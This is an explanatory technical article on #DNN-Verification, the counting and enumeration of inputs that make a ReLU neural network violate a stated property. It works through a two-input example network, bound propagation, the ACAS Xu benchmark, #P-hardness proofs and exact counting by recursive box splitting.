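# Counting and enumerating unsafe inputs of deep neural networks

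## From a yes-or-no answer to a quantity

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show how a trained neural network behaves on a whole region of inputs. The standard yes-or-no question is whether any input in the region makes the network break a stated rule. A harder question is how much of the region does so. This problem is called #DNN-Verification (DNN stands for deep neural network, and "#" is the usual sign for a counting problem in computer science). Locating the rule-breaking inputs is harder still, and this problem is called AllDNN-Verification or, in a parallel literature, preimage computation. Counting and locating these inputs are both #P-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact algorithm that works on every network, and most practical methods return bounds or estimates, with guarantees of varying strength.

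### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the results. In most of this literature that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive input unchanged (the ReLU is active) and turns a negative one into 0 (the ReLU is inactive). When the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a naive solver may have to work through 2ⁿ cases for a network with n ReLUs.

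The following network is small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLUs and one output, y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = 0.25 − h₁ + h₂

A *property* of a network consists of a precondition, which defines a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet for every input in that region. For the example network, let the region be the unit square, with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1, and let the postcondition be that y is at least 0. The input (0.5, 0) gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.5 and y = 0.75, which meets the postcondition. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = −0.75, which violates it. An input in the region whose output violates the postcondition is an *unsafe input*, or a *violation*.

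In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), a verifier receives the network, the region and the negation of the desired rule, and decides whether some input in the region satisfies that negation. The answer SAT, for "satisfiable", means that some input in the region breaks the rule. UNSAT means that the rule holds on the whole region. For the example network, the correct answer is SAT, because (1, 1) is a counterexample.

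Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but no single input can confirm an UNSAT answer. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to prove it.

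*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines two standards for judging verifiers. A verifier is *sound* if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and *complete* if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Completeness rules out a program that always gives up, which would be sound but useless.

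Soundness proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of S-shaped "sigmoid" functions because it is faster to compute. This function never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input a few millionths above 15 gives a slightly smaller output than 15 itself. According to the same paper, such discrepancies are large enough in neural networks to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce.

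### What a SAT answer leaves out

An UNSAT answer proves that no input breaks the rule, but a SAT answer shows only that at least one does. If we change the constant in the example network from 0.25 to 0.9, so that y = 0.9 − h₁ + h₂, the input (1, 1) gives y = −0.1 and the answer is still SAT. A verifier might well return the same counterexample for both networks, yet the original breaks the rule on about 21% of the square and the altered one on less than 0.4%.

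Larger networks can differ just as widely. Marzari and colleagues computed the exact share of the region that broke the same rule in three two-input networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. The shares were 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. The geometry can also vary. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in a follow-up paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, that one failing network may have a single small patch of violations around the counterexample while another has many patches scattered widely over the region.

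There is also a statistical argument against stopping at SAT. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, observe that training is a random process and that designers usually claim only that a network behaves well with high probability. On that view, finding a violation is unsurprising, and the verifier needs to check whether there are many. The argument is weaker where a single failure is intolerable, because a SAT answer alone may then be reason enough to reject the network.

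The unsafe set, written Γ, contains every input in the property's region that breaks the rule. #DNN-Verification is the problem of computing the size of Γ. Dividing that size by the size of the whole region gives the *violation rate*, which is usually a more convenient answer. The *safe rate* is one minus the violation rate. AllDNN-Verification is the problem of returning the set itself, either Γ or its safe complement. Anyone who has the set can compute its size, so AllDNN-Verification is at least as hard as #DNN-Verification. But the violation rate isn't enough to recover the set, because many different arrangements of unsafe inputs can give the same rate, such as 21%.

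### The unsafe set of the example, by hand

The example network has two ReLUs, so there are only a few cases to consider. An input is unsafe when 0.25 − h₁ + h₂ < 0, which means h₁ exceeds h₂ by more than 0.25.

Suppose first that x₁ ≤ x₂. Then h₂ = 0, and the input is unsafe exactly when x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0.25, that is, when x₁ + x₂ > 1.25. The points satisfying this inequality form a right-angled triangle with legs of 0.75 in the top right corner of the square. The triangle is symmetric about the diagonal, so half of it lies where x₁ ≤ x₂, with area ½ × ½ × 0.75² = 18/128.

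Now suppose x₁ > x₂, so h₂ = x₁ − x₂. An input can be unsafe only if h₁ is positive, in which case y = 0.25 − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 1.25 − 2x₂. The input is therefore unsafe exactly when x₂ > 0.625. Since x₁ is larger still, h₁ is then positive, as required. The unsafe inputs on this side of the diagonal form a right-angled triangle with legs of 0.375 and area ½ × 0.375² = 9/128.

The violation rate is therefore 18/128 + 9/128 = 27/128, or about 21.1%. The two triangles together form a four-sided shape with corners at (0.25, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0.625) and (0.625, 0.625). The inequalities x₂ > 0.625 and x₁ + x₂ > 1.25 describe it completely. For this network, the answer to #DNN-Verification is 27/128, and the answer to AllDNN-Verification is the pair of inequalities.

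The same steps work for any constant b between 0 and 1 in place of 0.25, and give a violation rate of 3(1 − b)²/8. With b = 0.9, the rate is 0.375%, the figure given above for the altered network.

### Counting points, measuring volume and weighting inputs

The unit square contains infinitely many points, so a literal count of unsafe inputs needs a grid. Marzari and colleagues assume one "without loss of generality", on the ground that a machine can represent only so many decimal digits. With a step of 0.01 the square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and in their own two-input toy network 8,951 of them, or 87.7%, are unsafe. The alternative is to measure volume, which for two inputs means area. For the example network the two approaches agree closely, and any gap shrinks as the grid becomes fine:

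| Grid step | Points in the square | Unsafe points | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 26 | 21.49% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 2,147 | 21.05% |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 211,125 | 21.07% |
| None (area) | – | – | 21.09% |

Checking every grid point is easy here but quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, a step of 0.01 already gives more than ten billion points.

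The agreement also depends on an evenly spaced grid, but the floating-point numbers a computer stores are closer together near zero. Of the 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, fewer than 1% lie above one half. Every unsafe input of the example network has x₂ above 0.625, so a count over all pairs of representable inputs would give a violation rate below 1%. Assuming "machine precision" is therefore safe only if the term means a fixed number of decimal places.

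Rounding errors in a network's output usually affect a violation rate less than a yes-or-no answer. The 2026 competition checked the inputs of counterexamples strictly but allowed an error of 0.0001 in the outputs. A counterexample that needed this allowance still scored full points, but it could not overturn another tool's UNSAT. For the example network, moving the threshold for y by 0.0001 changes the violation rate by less than 0.006 percentage points. But ReLU networks can have regions where the output is constant, and the rate can jump when the threshold crosses that value. If the constant 0.25 were 0, y would equal exactly 0 on a triangle that fills a quarter of the square. The violation rate would then be 37.5% if those inputs count as safe and 62.5% if they don't. Boetius and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur when they prove that their method is complete, and they note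 that a tiny shift of the threshold avoids the problem.

Counting and measuring volume both treat all inputs in the region as equally likely. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge this and mention weighted counting, in which the user assigns different weights to different inputs, as an extension. Boetius and colleagues include a distribution over inputs in the problem itself. Their problem, *probabilistic verification*, concerns the probability of some output under that distribution, and #DNN-Verification is the special case with a single probability and a uniform distribution.

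A violation rate is a failure probability only for inputs spread evenly over the region, and the choice of distribution can matter more than any error in the counting. In the example network, evenly spread inputs are unsafe with probability 27/128, about 21%. If large values of x₂ are more common, with probability density 2x₂, the same unsafe set has probability 45/128, about 35%. If small values are more common, with density 2(1 − x₂), the probability falls to 9/128, about 7%.

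### Bound propagation

Solving cases by hand does not scale, and testing individual points proves nothing about the points between them. The main tool for proving something about a whole region at once is *bound propagation*, which takes a range for each input, carries these ranges through the layers, and gives an output range guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce in that region. The region is usually a *box*, the product of one interval per input.

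The simplest version is interval arithmetic. In the lower right quarter of the square, x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [0, 0.5]. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₁ lies in [0, 0.5]. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [0, 1], and so does h₂. The smallest value these ranges allow for y is 0.25 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.25, and the largest is 0.25 − 0 + 1 = 1.25.

For the rule that y is at least 0, a lower bound of 0 or more on y proves the whole box safe, and an upper bound below 0 proves the whole box unsafe. Any other interval is inconclusive, including the [−0.25, 1.25] found here. The box is entirely safe, since y never falls below 0.25 on it. Interval arithmetic can't show this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. The value −0.25 would require h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, but h₁ reaches 0.5 only at (1, 0.5), where h₂ is also 0.5.

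Linear relaxation repairs much of the loss by keeping track of the inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed a general form of it, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The idea is to trap each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then the line through its values at the two ends lies above it everywhere in between:

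ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the lower right quarter, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, which gives h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.25. The other ReLU needs no approximation, because x₁ − x₂ is never negative there and h₂ is simply x₁ − x₂. Since h₁ enters y with a minus sign, an upper line for h₁ yields a lower bound for y:

y ≥ 0.25 − [0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.25] + (x₁ − x₂) = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂

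A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner. Here the corner is (0.5, 0.5), where the bound equals 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 0. So y is at least 0 on the whole box, which proves the box safe even though the bound is loose (the true minimum is 0.25). In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution backwards, layer by layer, and picks the upper or lower line for each unit according to the sign of the weight that multiplies it. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues reported that this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

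Splitting the box is another way to gain precision. Cutting the lower right quarter at x₂ = 0.25, and then the upper piece at x₁ = 0.75, gives three boxes that plain interval arithmetic proves safe. Combining bounding with splitting is called *branch and bound*, and Boetius and colleagues note that it can turn an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, combines branch and bound with a descendant of CROWN.

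A bound can also prove that a box is entirely unsafe, which matters for counting. On the box with x₁ in [0.75, 1] and x₂ in [0.875, 1], interval bounds show that y lies in [−0.75, −0.25], so every input there is a violation. That box covers 1/32 of the square. Together with the safe quarter, it shows that the example network's violation rate is between 3.1% and 75%.

### ACAS Xu and the property φ2

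The most common benchmark in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells the aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues used a prototype of these networks as their case study. They mention that earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faulty inputs between the simulated ones.

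The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Rules that compare several scores fit the single-output pattern of the worked example, because an extra layer can compute the margin by which a rule holds and the verifier can check the sign of that margin.

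The property known as φ2 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower. Its region requires a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second, with any angle and heading. The rule is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options. Katz and colleagues tested φ2 on 36 of the networks. It failed on 35 and held on one. (Marzari and colleagues put the number of failing networks at 34.)

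Violation rates for φ2 are percentages of a small region, which fills about one part in five thousand of the whole input space, judging by the input ranges that Katz and colleagues give for the networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and φ2 applies only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn. They can therefore keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues report was later judged acceptable. In this literature, "unsafe" means only "breaks the stated rule". The networks remain useful for comparing methods, and the 2026 competition still included an ACAS Xu benchmark.

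### Where the question came from

Baluta and colleagues posed the counting question in 2019 for binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose units each output one of two values. When the inputs are made of bits, there are finitely many of them, so counting the violations needs no grid. The network and the property can also be translated into a Boolean formula, and tools for counting the solutions of such formulas already existed. This method does not work for ordinary networks with continuous values, because binarising a network generally changes which inputs violate the property. In 2023, Marzari and colleagues gave this as a reason to define the problem directly for general networks, and named it #DNN-Verification.

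Another group had developed nearly the same idea in terms of preimages. The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it, so the unsafe set of the example network is the preimage of the negative numbers, restricted to the unit square. *PREMAP* (2024) illustrates the idea with a network that assigns each point of a square car park to one of four lots. Ordinary verification would check whether the network assigns every point in some area to lot 1. The preimage of "lot 1" is the set of all points that the network assigns to that lot.

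Kotha and colleagues published *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) in the same year as the first paper on #DNN-Verification. Their method uses the condition on the output to tighten the ranges inside the network. The same reasoning works on the example network. If y is negative, then h₁ must exceed 0.25, because h₂ is never negative, so x₁ + x₂ must exceed 1.25. This gives one of the two inequalities found above without splitting the problem into cases. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) followed within months. It describes part of the preimage as a union of disjoint *polytopes*, bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and lists quantitative verification among its applications.

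Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) state in a footnote to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the 2023 papers on counting and on preimages addressed the same underlying problem independently and under different names. Their own paper uses the two names interchangeably.

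## Why exact counting is intractable

Solving the two-ReLU network by hand took only two cases. Larger networks have far more, and complexity theory gives good reason to believe that no algorithm can always avoid working through them. In the paper that named #DNN-Verification, Marzari and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, a large class of counting problems. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. The translation works for inputs of 0 and 1 but needs a repair to cover continuous inputs.

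### NP, #P and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size n, such as n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, from which the verifiers' answer SAT takes its name. A formula contains variables that are true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* joins literals with "or", and the formula joins clauses with "and". In 3-SAT, each clause has three literals, and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it belongs to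 NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore show that P = NP, which few researchers believe.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding problems of counting valid certificates. One of these is #3SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that make a formula true, which is #P-complete. A *reduction* translates one problem into another. A reduction between yes-or-no problems only has to preserve the answer, but one between counting problems must let us recover the number of solutions. The simplest way to do this is to match the solutions of the two problems one to one.

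Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Suppose there are n workers, n jobs and a list of who can do what. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a way to fill every job with a different worker, if there is one, but counting all the ways is #P-complete.

### Turning a formula into a network

Katz and colleagues designed the reduction to show that ordinary yes-or-no verification is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues observed that it also preserves the number of solutions. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

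c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three literals are 0, then c = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the second term is 0 and c = 1. The ReLU keeps c from exceeding 1 when two or three literals are true. The network's output y is the sum of the clause values, so with m clauses, y equals m exactly when every clause is true. If the rule requires y < m, each violation is an assignment that makes the formula true.

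As an example, take the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃), which is true unless all three variables are equal. The network is

y = [1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)] + [1 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)]

The network outputs y = 1 at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and y = 2 at the other six points. The formula has six solutions and the network has six unsafe inputs out of eight, a violation rate of 75%. The network uses only one ReLU per clause, so the translation is fast. A polynomial-time algorithm for #DNN-Verification would therefore count the solutions of every 3-SAT formula.

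That makes the problem #P-hard. To be #P-complete, it must also belong to #P. It does on a finite grid, because each unsafe input is a short list of digits that anyone can check by running the network once.

### Why the reduction needs inputs of 0 and 1

Marzari and colleagues assume inputs of 0 and 1 "for simplicity" and add that a finer discretisation can relax the assumption. They also state that any input with y = m must consist of zeros and ones, which is false if inputs can take values in between. If every input is 0.5, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause outputs 1 and y = m for any formula.

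The error can be large. With three variables, there are eight clauses that use each variable once. The formula containing all eight has no solution, because every assignment makes one of them false. Yet its network outputs the full score of 8 wherever the distances from the three inputs to their nearest whole numbers add up to at least 1. This region fills exactly one sixth of the unit cube and contains 231 of the 1,331 points of a grid with step 0.1.

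Katz and colleagues were aware that verifiers work with intervals, so they added an extra component for each input, with a small number ε:

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

The component's value must lie between 0 and ε, which is meant to force x to within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, which the requirement allows, so the component as written does not exclude the middle of the interval.

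The NP-completeness result still holds, although Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, had to repair flaws in both halves of the original proof. The earlier version of their paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), describes a flaw concerning certificates, which is that guessing a real-valued input is not a workable procedure without a limit on how many digits it needs. Sälzer and Lange also showed that verification is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

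A construction that does exclude the middle appears in work on a neighbouring problem. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use a function that is 0 when every input is 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. For inputs between 0 and 1, it amounts to subtracting, for each input, the distance to the nearer end of the interval:

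d(x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1)

If we subtract d(x) for every input from the clause total, y equals m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the formula is true. On any grid that includes 0 and 1, however fine, the number of unsafe inputs then equals the number of solutions to the formula. This change removes the 231 false solutions for the eight-clause formula.

### Volume is hard too

With continuous inputs, this repaired network has finitely many unsafe inputs, so their total volume is zero. Proving that the volume of unsafe inputs is hard to compute therefore requires a different argument.

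One route goes through geometry. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, showed that computing the volume of a polyhedron from a list of its facets or its vertices is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. (The permanent is the determinant without its minus signs. For a matrix of zeros and ones that records which worker can do which job, it is the number of ways to fill all the jobs.) A small network can represent any polytope. If the polytope consists of the points with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i, then the network

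y = −Σ max(0, aᵢ·x − bᵢ)

satisfies the rule y ≥ 0 exactly on the polytope. An algorithm that computed exact violation rates for networks with one hidden layer could therefore compute the volume of any polytope. The exact rate is #P-hard even when the safe set is a single convex piece.

Randomised algorithms can approximate the volume of a convex set well. *Volume*, an entry in an online catalogue of polytope problems, describes a method by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan that comes within any chosen relative error with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in the size of the description and the inverse of the error. Deterministic algorithms do much worse in at least one setting. Bárány and Füredi (1987) showed in *Computing the Volume is Difficult* that if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm returns upper and lower bounds on the volume of a convex set in d dimensions, the ratio between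 the bounds is at least (cd/log d)ᵈ for some sets, where c is a constant. Such results assume that the algorithm can learn about the set only by querying individual points (Lovász and Simonovits, 1993), so they do not rule out a better deterministic method that reads the inequalities of a polytope directly.

The unsafe set of a network need not be convex, and formulas lead to much worse shapes. Stargalla and colleagues adjust their network so that every solution of a formula contributes the same number of linear regions, the pieces on which the network is a single linear formula. The same idea works for volume. Let sᵢ be the sum of the literals in clause i, and let D be the sum of d(x) over all n inputs, which is the total distance to the nearest corner of the unit cube. Define

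y = Σ max(0, 1 − 2sᵢ) + D − ½

and let the rule be y ≥ 0. If D is at least ½, the input is safe. If D is less than ½, the nearest corner decides:

- If that corner makes the formula true, every clause contains a literal above ½. All the clause terms vanish and y = D − ½, which is negative, so the input is unsafe.
- If that corner makes some clause false, the literals of that clause add up to at most D. Its term is at least 1 − 2D, so y is at least ½ − D, and the input is safe.

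The unsafe set therefore consists of one small simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) at each corner that makes the formula true. Each simplex has volume 1/(2ⁿ n!), so a formula with k solutions gives a violation rate of k/(2ⁿ n!). The earlier formula, with three variables and six solutions, gives a violation rate of 6/48, or 12.5%. Multiplying the exact rate by 2ⁿ n! recovers k, so computing the rate exactly is #P-hard.

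### Listing the unsafe set

In their follow-up paper on enumeration, Marzari and colleagues note that AllDNN-Verification inherits this hardness. The answer to an enumeration problem can also be too long to write down.

Removing all the clauses from the last network leaves y = D − ½, which needs only one ReLU per input. Every corner of the cube then has its own unsafe simplex, and no two touch. The violation rate is 1/n!, which is easy to work out by hand. But a list of polytopes that covers the unsafe set exactly must have at least 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. The inequality y < 0 describes the same set more briefly, but it is just the definition of an unsafe input.

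Some unsafe sets cannot even be described exactly by a finite list of boxes. In the two-input example of the previous section, one edge of the unsafe set runs along the sloping line x₁ + x₂ = 1.25, which boxes can only approximate.

If a method treats each linear region separately, the number of cases it will face is also hard to predict. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard under each of six definitions used in the literature, even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, merely deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-complete under four of the six.

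### Constant factors and percentage points

When exact counting is intractable, we can approximate the count, but how much this helps depends on how we measure the error. The altered example network, with the constant 0.9, has a violation rate of 0.375%. An estimate within a factor of two must lie between about 0.19% and 0.75%. An estimate within one percentage point can be anything from 0% to 1.375%, so an estimate of 0% is acceptable even though the network has violations.

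Approximating the count within a constant factor is still intractable in the worst case. Such an approximation is zero exactly when the true count is zero, so an algorithm that guaranteed one could decide whether a formula has a solution, and hence solve 3-SAT. Marzari and colleagues conclude that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, however large, unless P = NP.

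Randomness does not remove the obstacle. Suppose a randomised polynomial-time algorithm approximated the count within a constant factor with probability at least 2/3. Repeating it would make errors rare. We could then use it to fix the variables of a formula one at a time, always choosing a value that leaves a positive count, and check the resulting assignment. This procedure would find a solution with high probability if one existed, and the check would ensure that it never reported a false one. Every problem in NP would then have a randomised algorithm of this kind, so RP would equal NP, which Stargalla and colleagues say is widely believed to be false.

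Approximate counting remains hard even if a verifier first rules out a count of zero, because any formula can be padded so that it certainly has a solution. The padding adds a switch variable and 100 dummy variables. When the switch is on, all other variables must be true, which gives one solution. When it is off, the original formula must hold and the dummies can take any values. The padded formula therefore has 1 + 2¹⁰⁰k solutions, where k is the number of solutions of the original. Even an approximation within a factor of a billion is enough to tell whether k is zero. An algorithm can get around this argument by calling a verifier repeatedly during the approximation, but each call can take exponential time.

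Estimating the violation rate to within a fixed number of percentage points takes little computation: draw random inputs, run the network on each and report the share that are unsafe. About 26,500 draws put the estimate within one percentage point of the true rate with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of inputs or the size of the network. This doesn't contradict the hardness results. For a formula with 20 variables and a single solution, the network built above has a violation rate of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. Sampling will almost certainly return 0%, which is within one percentage point of the true rate but doesn't show whether the formula has a solution.

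An intermediate requirement between these two is that the error shrink along with the quantity itself, but more slowly. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025) study this requirement in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* for the integral of a network's output over the unit cube. They translate a formula into a network with three hidden layers. If the formula has no solution, the output is 0 everywhere. If it has one, the output is 1 on a small cube near that solution, and the integral is at least 1/(2 + η)ⁿ, where η can be any fixed positive number. An algorithm accurate enough to distinguish these cases solves satisfiability, so the difficulty of satisfiability limits how fast it can be.

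The error of random sampling, relative to the root-mean-square size of the output, falls roughly as 1/√N after N steps of computation. Feischl and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponent ½ for all such networks, even if it reads every weight. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method for satisfiability when clauses are long. They call the hypothesis widely believed but still open. Because the error is relative to the size of the output, the theorem does not limit methods that only aim for an error within a fixed number of percentage points.

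The same paper gives fast integration methods for networks with one hidden layer. This is consistent with the polytope argument that computing the exact violation rate is #P-hard for those networks. The integral adds up the outputs, while the violation rate is the fraction of inputs where the output is negative, which can be much harder to compute.

### What worst-case hardness says about a trained network

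#P-hardness rules out, under standard assumptions, a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on *every* network. It says little about any particular one. The networks in these proofs have logic puzzles written into their weights, and nobody trains a network to do that. Boetius and colleagues make the same point when they remark that the hardness result does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. Their own method solved a set of robustness problems on the ACAS Xu networks in 21 seconds on average.

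The theorems also describe how difficulty grows, but a given application has a fixed number of inputs. If the number of layers is fixed too, the number of linear regions grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, though the bound can still be very large. A layer of 50 ReLUs can cut a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so the bound for the six layers of an ACAS Xu network is roughly 10³⁸. The actual number may be far smaller, but the polynomial bound doesn't show that. If depth can grow, even a single input is enough for the limit on integration that Feischl and colleagues prove, provided that the number of layers increases with the required accuracy.

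Simple restrictions on the weights don't guarantee that the problem is easy either. The hard networks of Feischl and colleagues have sparse connections, outputs between 0 and 1, and weights from a small fixed set. Their paper leaves open whether some useful family of networks allows faster integration.

It therefore takes an experiment to find out whether a given trained network's unsafe inputs are easy to count exactly, and the early results were discouraging. The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues tested in 2023, which splits the region recursively, needed more than three hours for each of their two-input networks. It failed to finish within 24 hours on any of the three five-input networks, although these also had only two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs.

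## Exact counts by splitting and by Boolean model counting

The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues tested in 2023 is a short program that calls an ordinary yes-or-no verifier. It splits the input region into boxes until each box is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones. It spends most of its running time on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, because boxes fit that boundary badly. A binarised network with bits as inputs has no such boundary, and a program can count its unsafe inputs as the solutions of a logical formula.

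### Splitting until every box is settled

The algorithm starts with the whole region and treats each box as follows:

1. Run the verifier to search for an unsafe input. If there is none, the box is safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, run the verifier again with the rule negated, to search for a safe input. If there is none, the whole box is unsafe and its full size goes into the count.
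3. If the box contains both kinds of input, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

Any sound and complete verifier will do, so the counter gets faster whenever verifiers do.

In the example network, the unsafe inputs are those with x₂ > 0.625 and x₁ + x₂ > 1.25. Suppose the algorithm cuts x₂ and x₁ in turn and stops at squares of side 1/8. Points on a shared edge belong to the box on the left or below, so no point counts twice. After the first cut, at x₂ = 0.5, the algorithm finds that the lower half of the region is safe. Two cuts later, it finds that the box with x₁ above 0.5 and x₂ above 0.75, which covers eight small squares, is wholly unsafe. At the end, 49 of the 64 small squares are safe, 12 are unsafe, and the slanted edge x₁ + x₂ = 1.25 cuts the other 3 in half. The algorithm has examined 25 boxes and run the verifier 44 times.

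The violation rate therefore lies between 12/64 and 15/64, or between 18.8% and 23.4%. Counting half of each remaining square as unsafe would give the true value, 13.5/64 = 27/128, but the verifier's answers show only that a square is mixed, not what fraction of it is unsafe.

### Why the work lies on the boundary

Cutting a mixed square into quarters gives one unsafe quarter, one safe quarter and two mixed quarters, which the slanted edge again cuts in half. Each time the side halves, the number of mixed squares doubles and their total area halves. At a side of 1/4096, the 1,536 mixed squares cover less than 0.01% of the region.

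The horizontal edge at x₂ = 0.625 adds no undecided squares, but only because the algorithm happens to cut at 5/8. If the edge were at 0.63, three more squares of side 1/8 would be undecided.

The number of undecided cells along the boundary grows rapidly with the number of inputs. A d-dimensional unit cube contains h⁻ᵈ cells of side h, and a boundary that crosses the cube passes through roughly h⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ of them. These undecided cells take up a fraction of about h of the volume, whatever the dimension. Reducing that fraction to 1% leaves about 100 undecided cells with two inputs, 100 million with five and 10¹⁸ with ten. The estimate is too high if the boundary depends on only a few of the inputs, because the algorithm then doesn't need to split the others.

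On a finite grid the recursion always ends, at single points if necessary. With continuous inputs it may never end, because the slanted edge passes through some box at every level. Marzari and colleagues' statement that their method does not require a grid if the verifier can handle continuous values is therefore right for each run of the verifier but not for the recursion as a whole. Boetius and colleagues mention that some verifiers split on the states of hidden ReLUs instead of on the inputs. The pieces are then polytopes, which can follow a slanted edge, but a counter has to compute their volumes.

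The results in the 2023 paper are consistent with this. The two-input networks took between 196 and 234 minutes, and every network with more inputs, including the ACAS Xu networks, reached the 24-hour limit.

Even the successful runs were slow for such small problems. The paper's main experiments with its approximate method used a grid of three decimal places. If the exact counter used the same grid, each two-input region had about a million points, and running such a small network on all of them would take about a billion multiplications, or a few seconds. Splitting should become faster than this exhaustive check as inputs are added, since five inputs already give 10¹⁵ grid points, but by then the boundary required too much computation for the splitting method as well.

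### What an incomplete verifier does to the count

Bound propagation is faster than a complete verifier but sometimes inconclusive. Marzari and colleagues warn in a footnote that an incomplete verifier, such as bound propagation, can make the final count too high. This happens if the algorithm stops at some box size and counts as unsafe every box that it could not prove safe.

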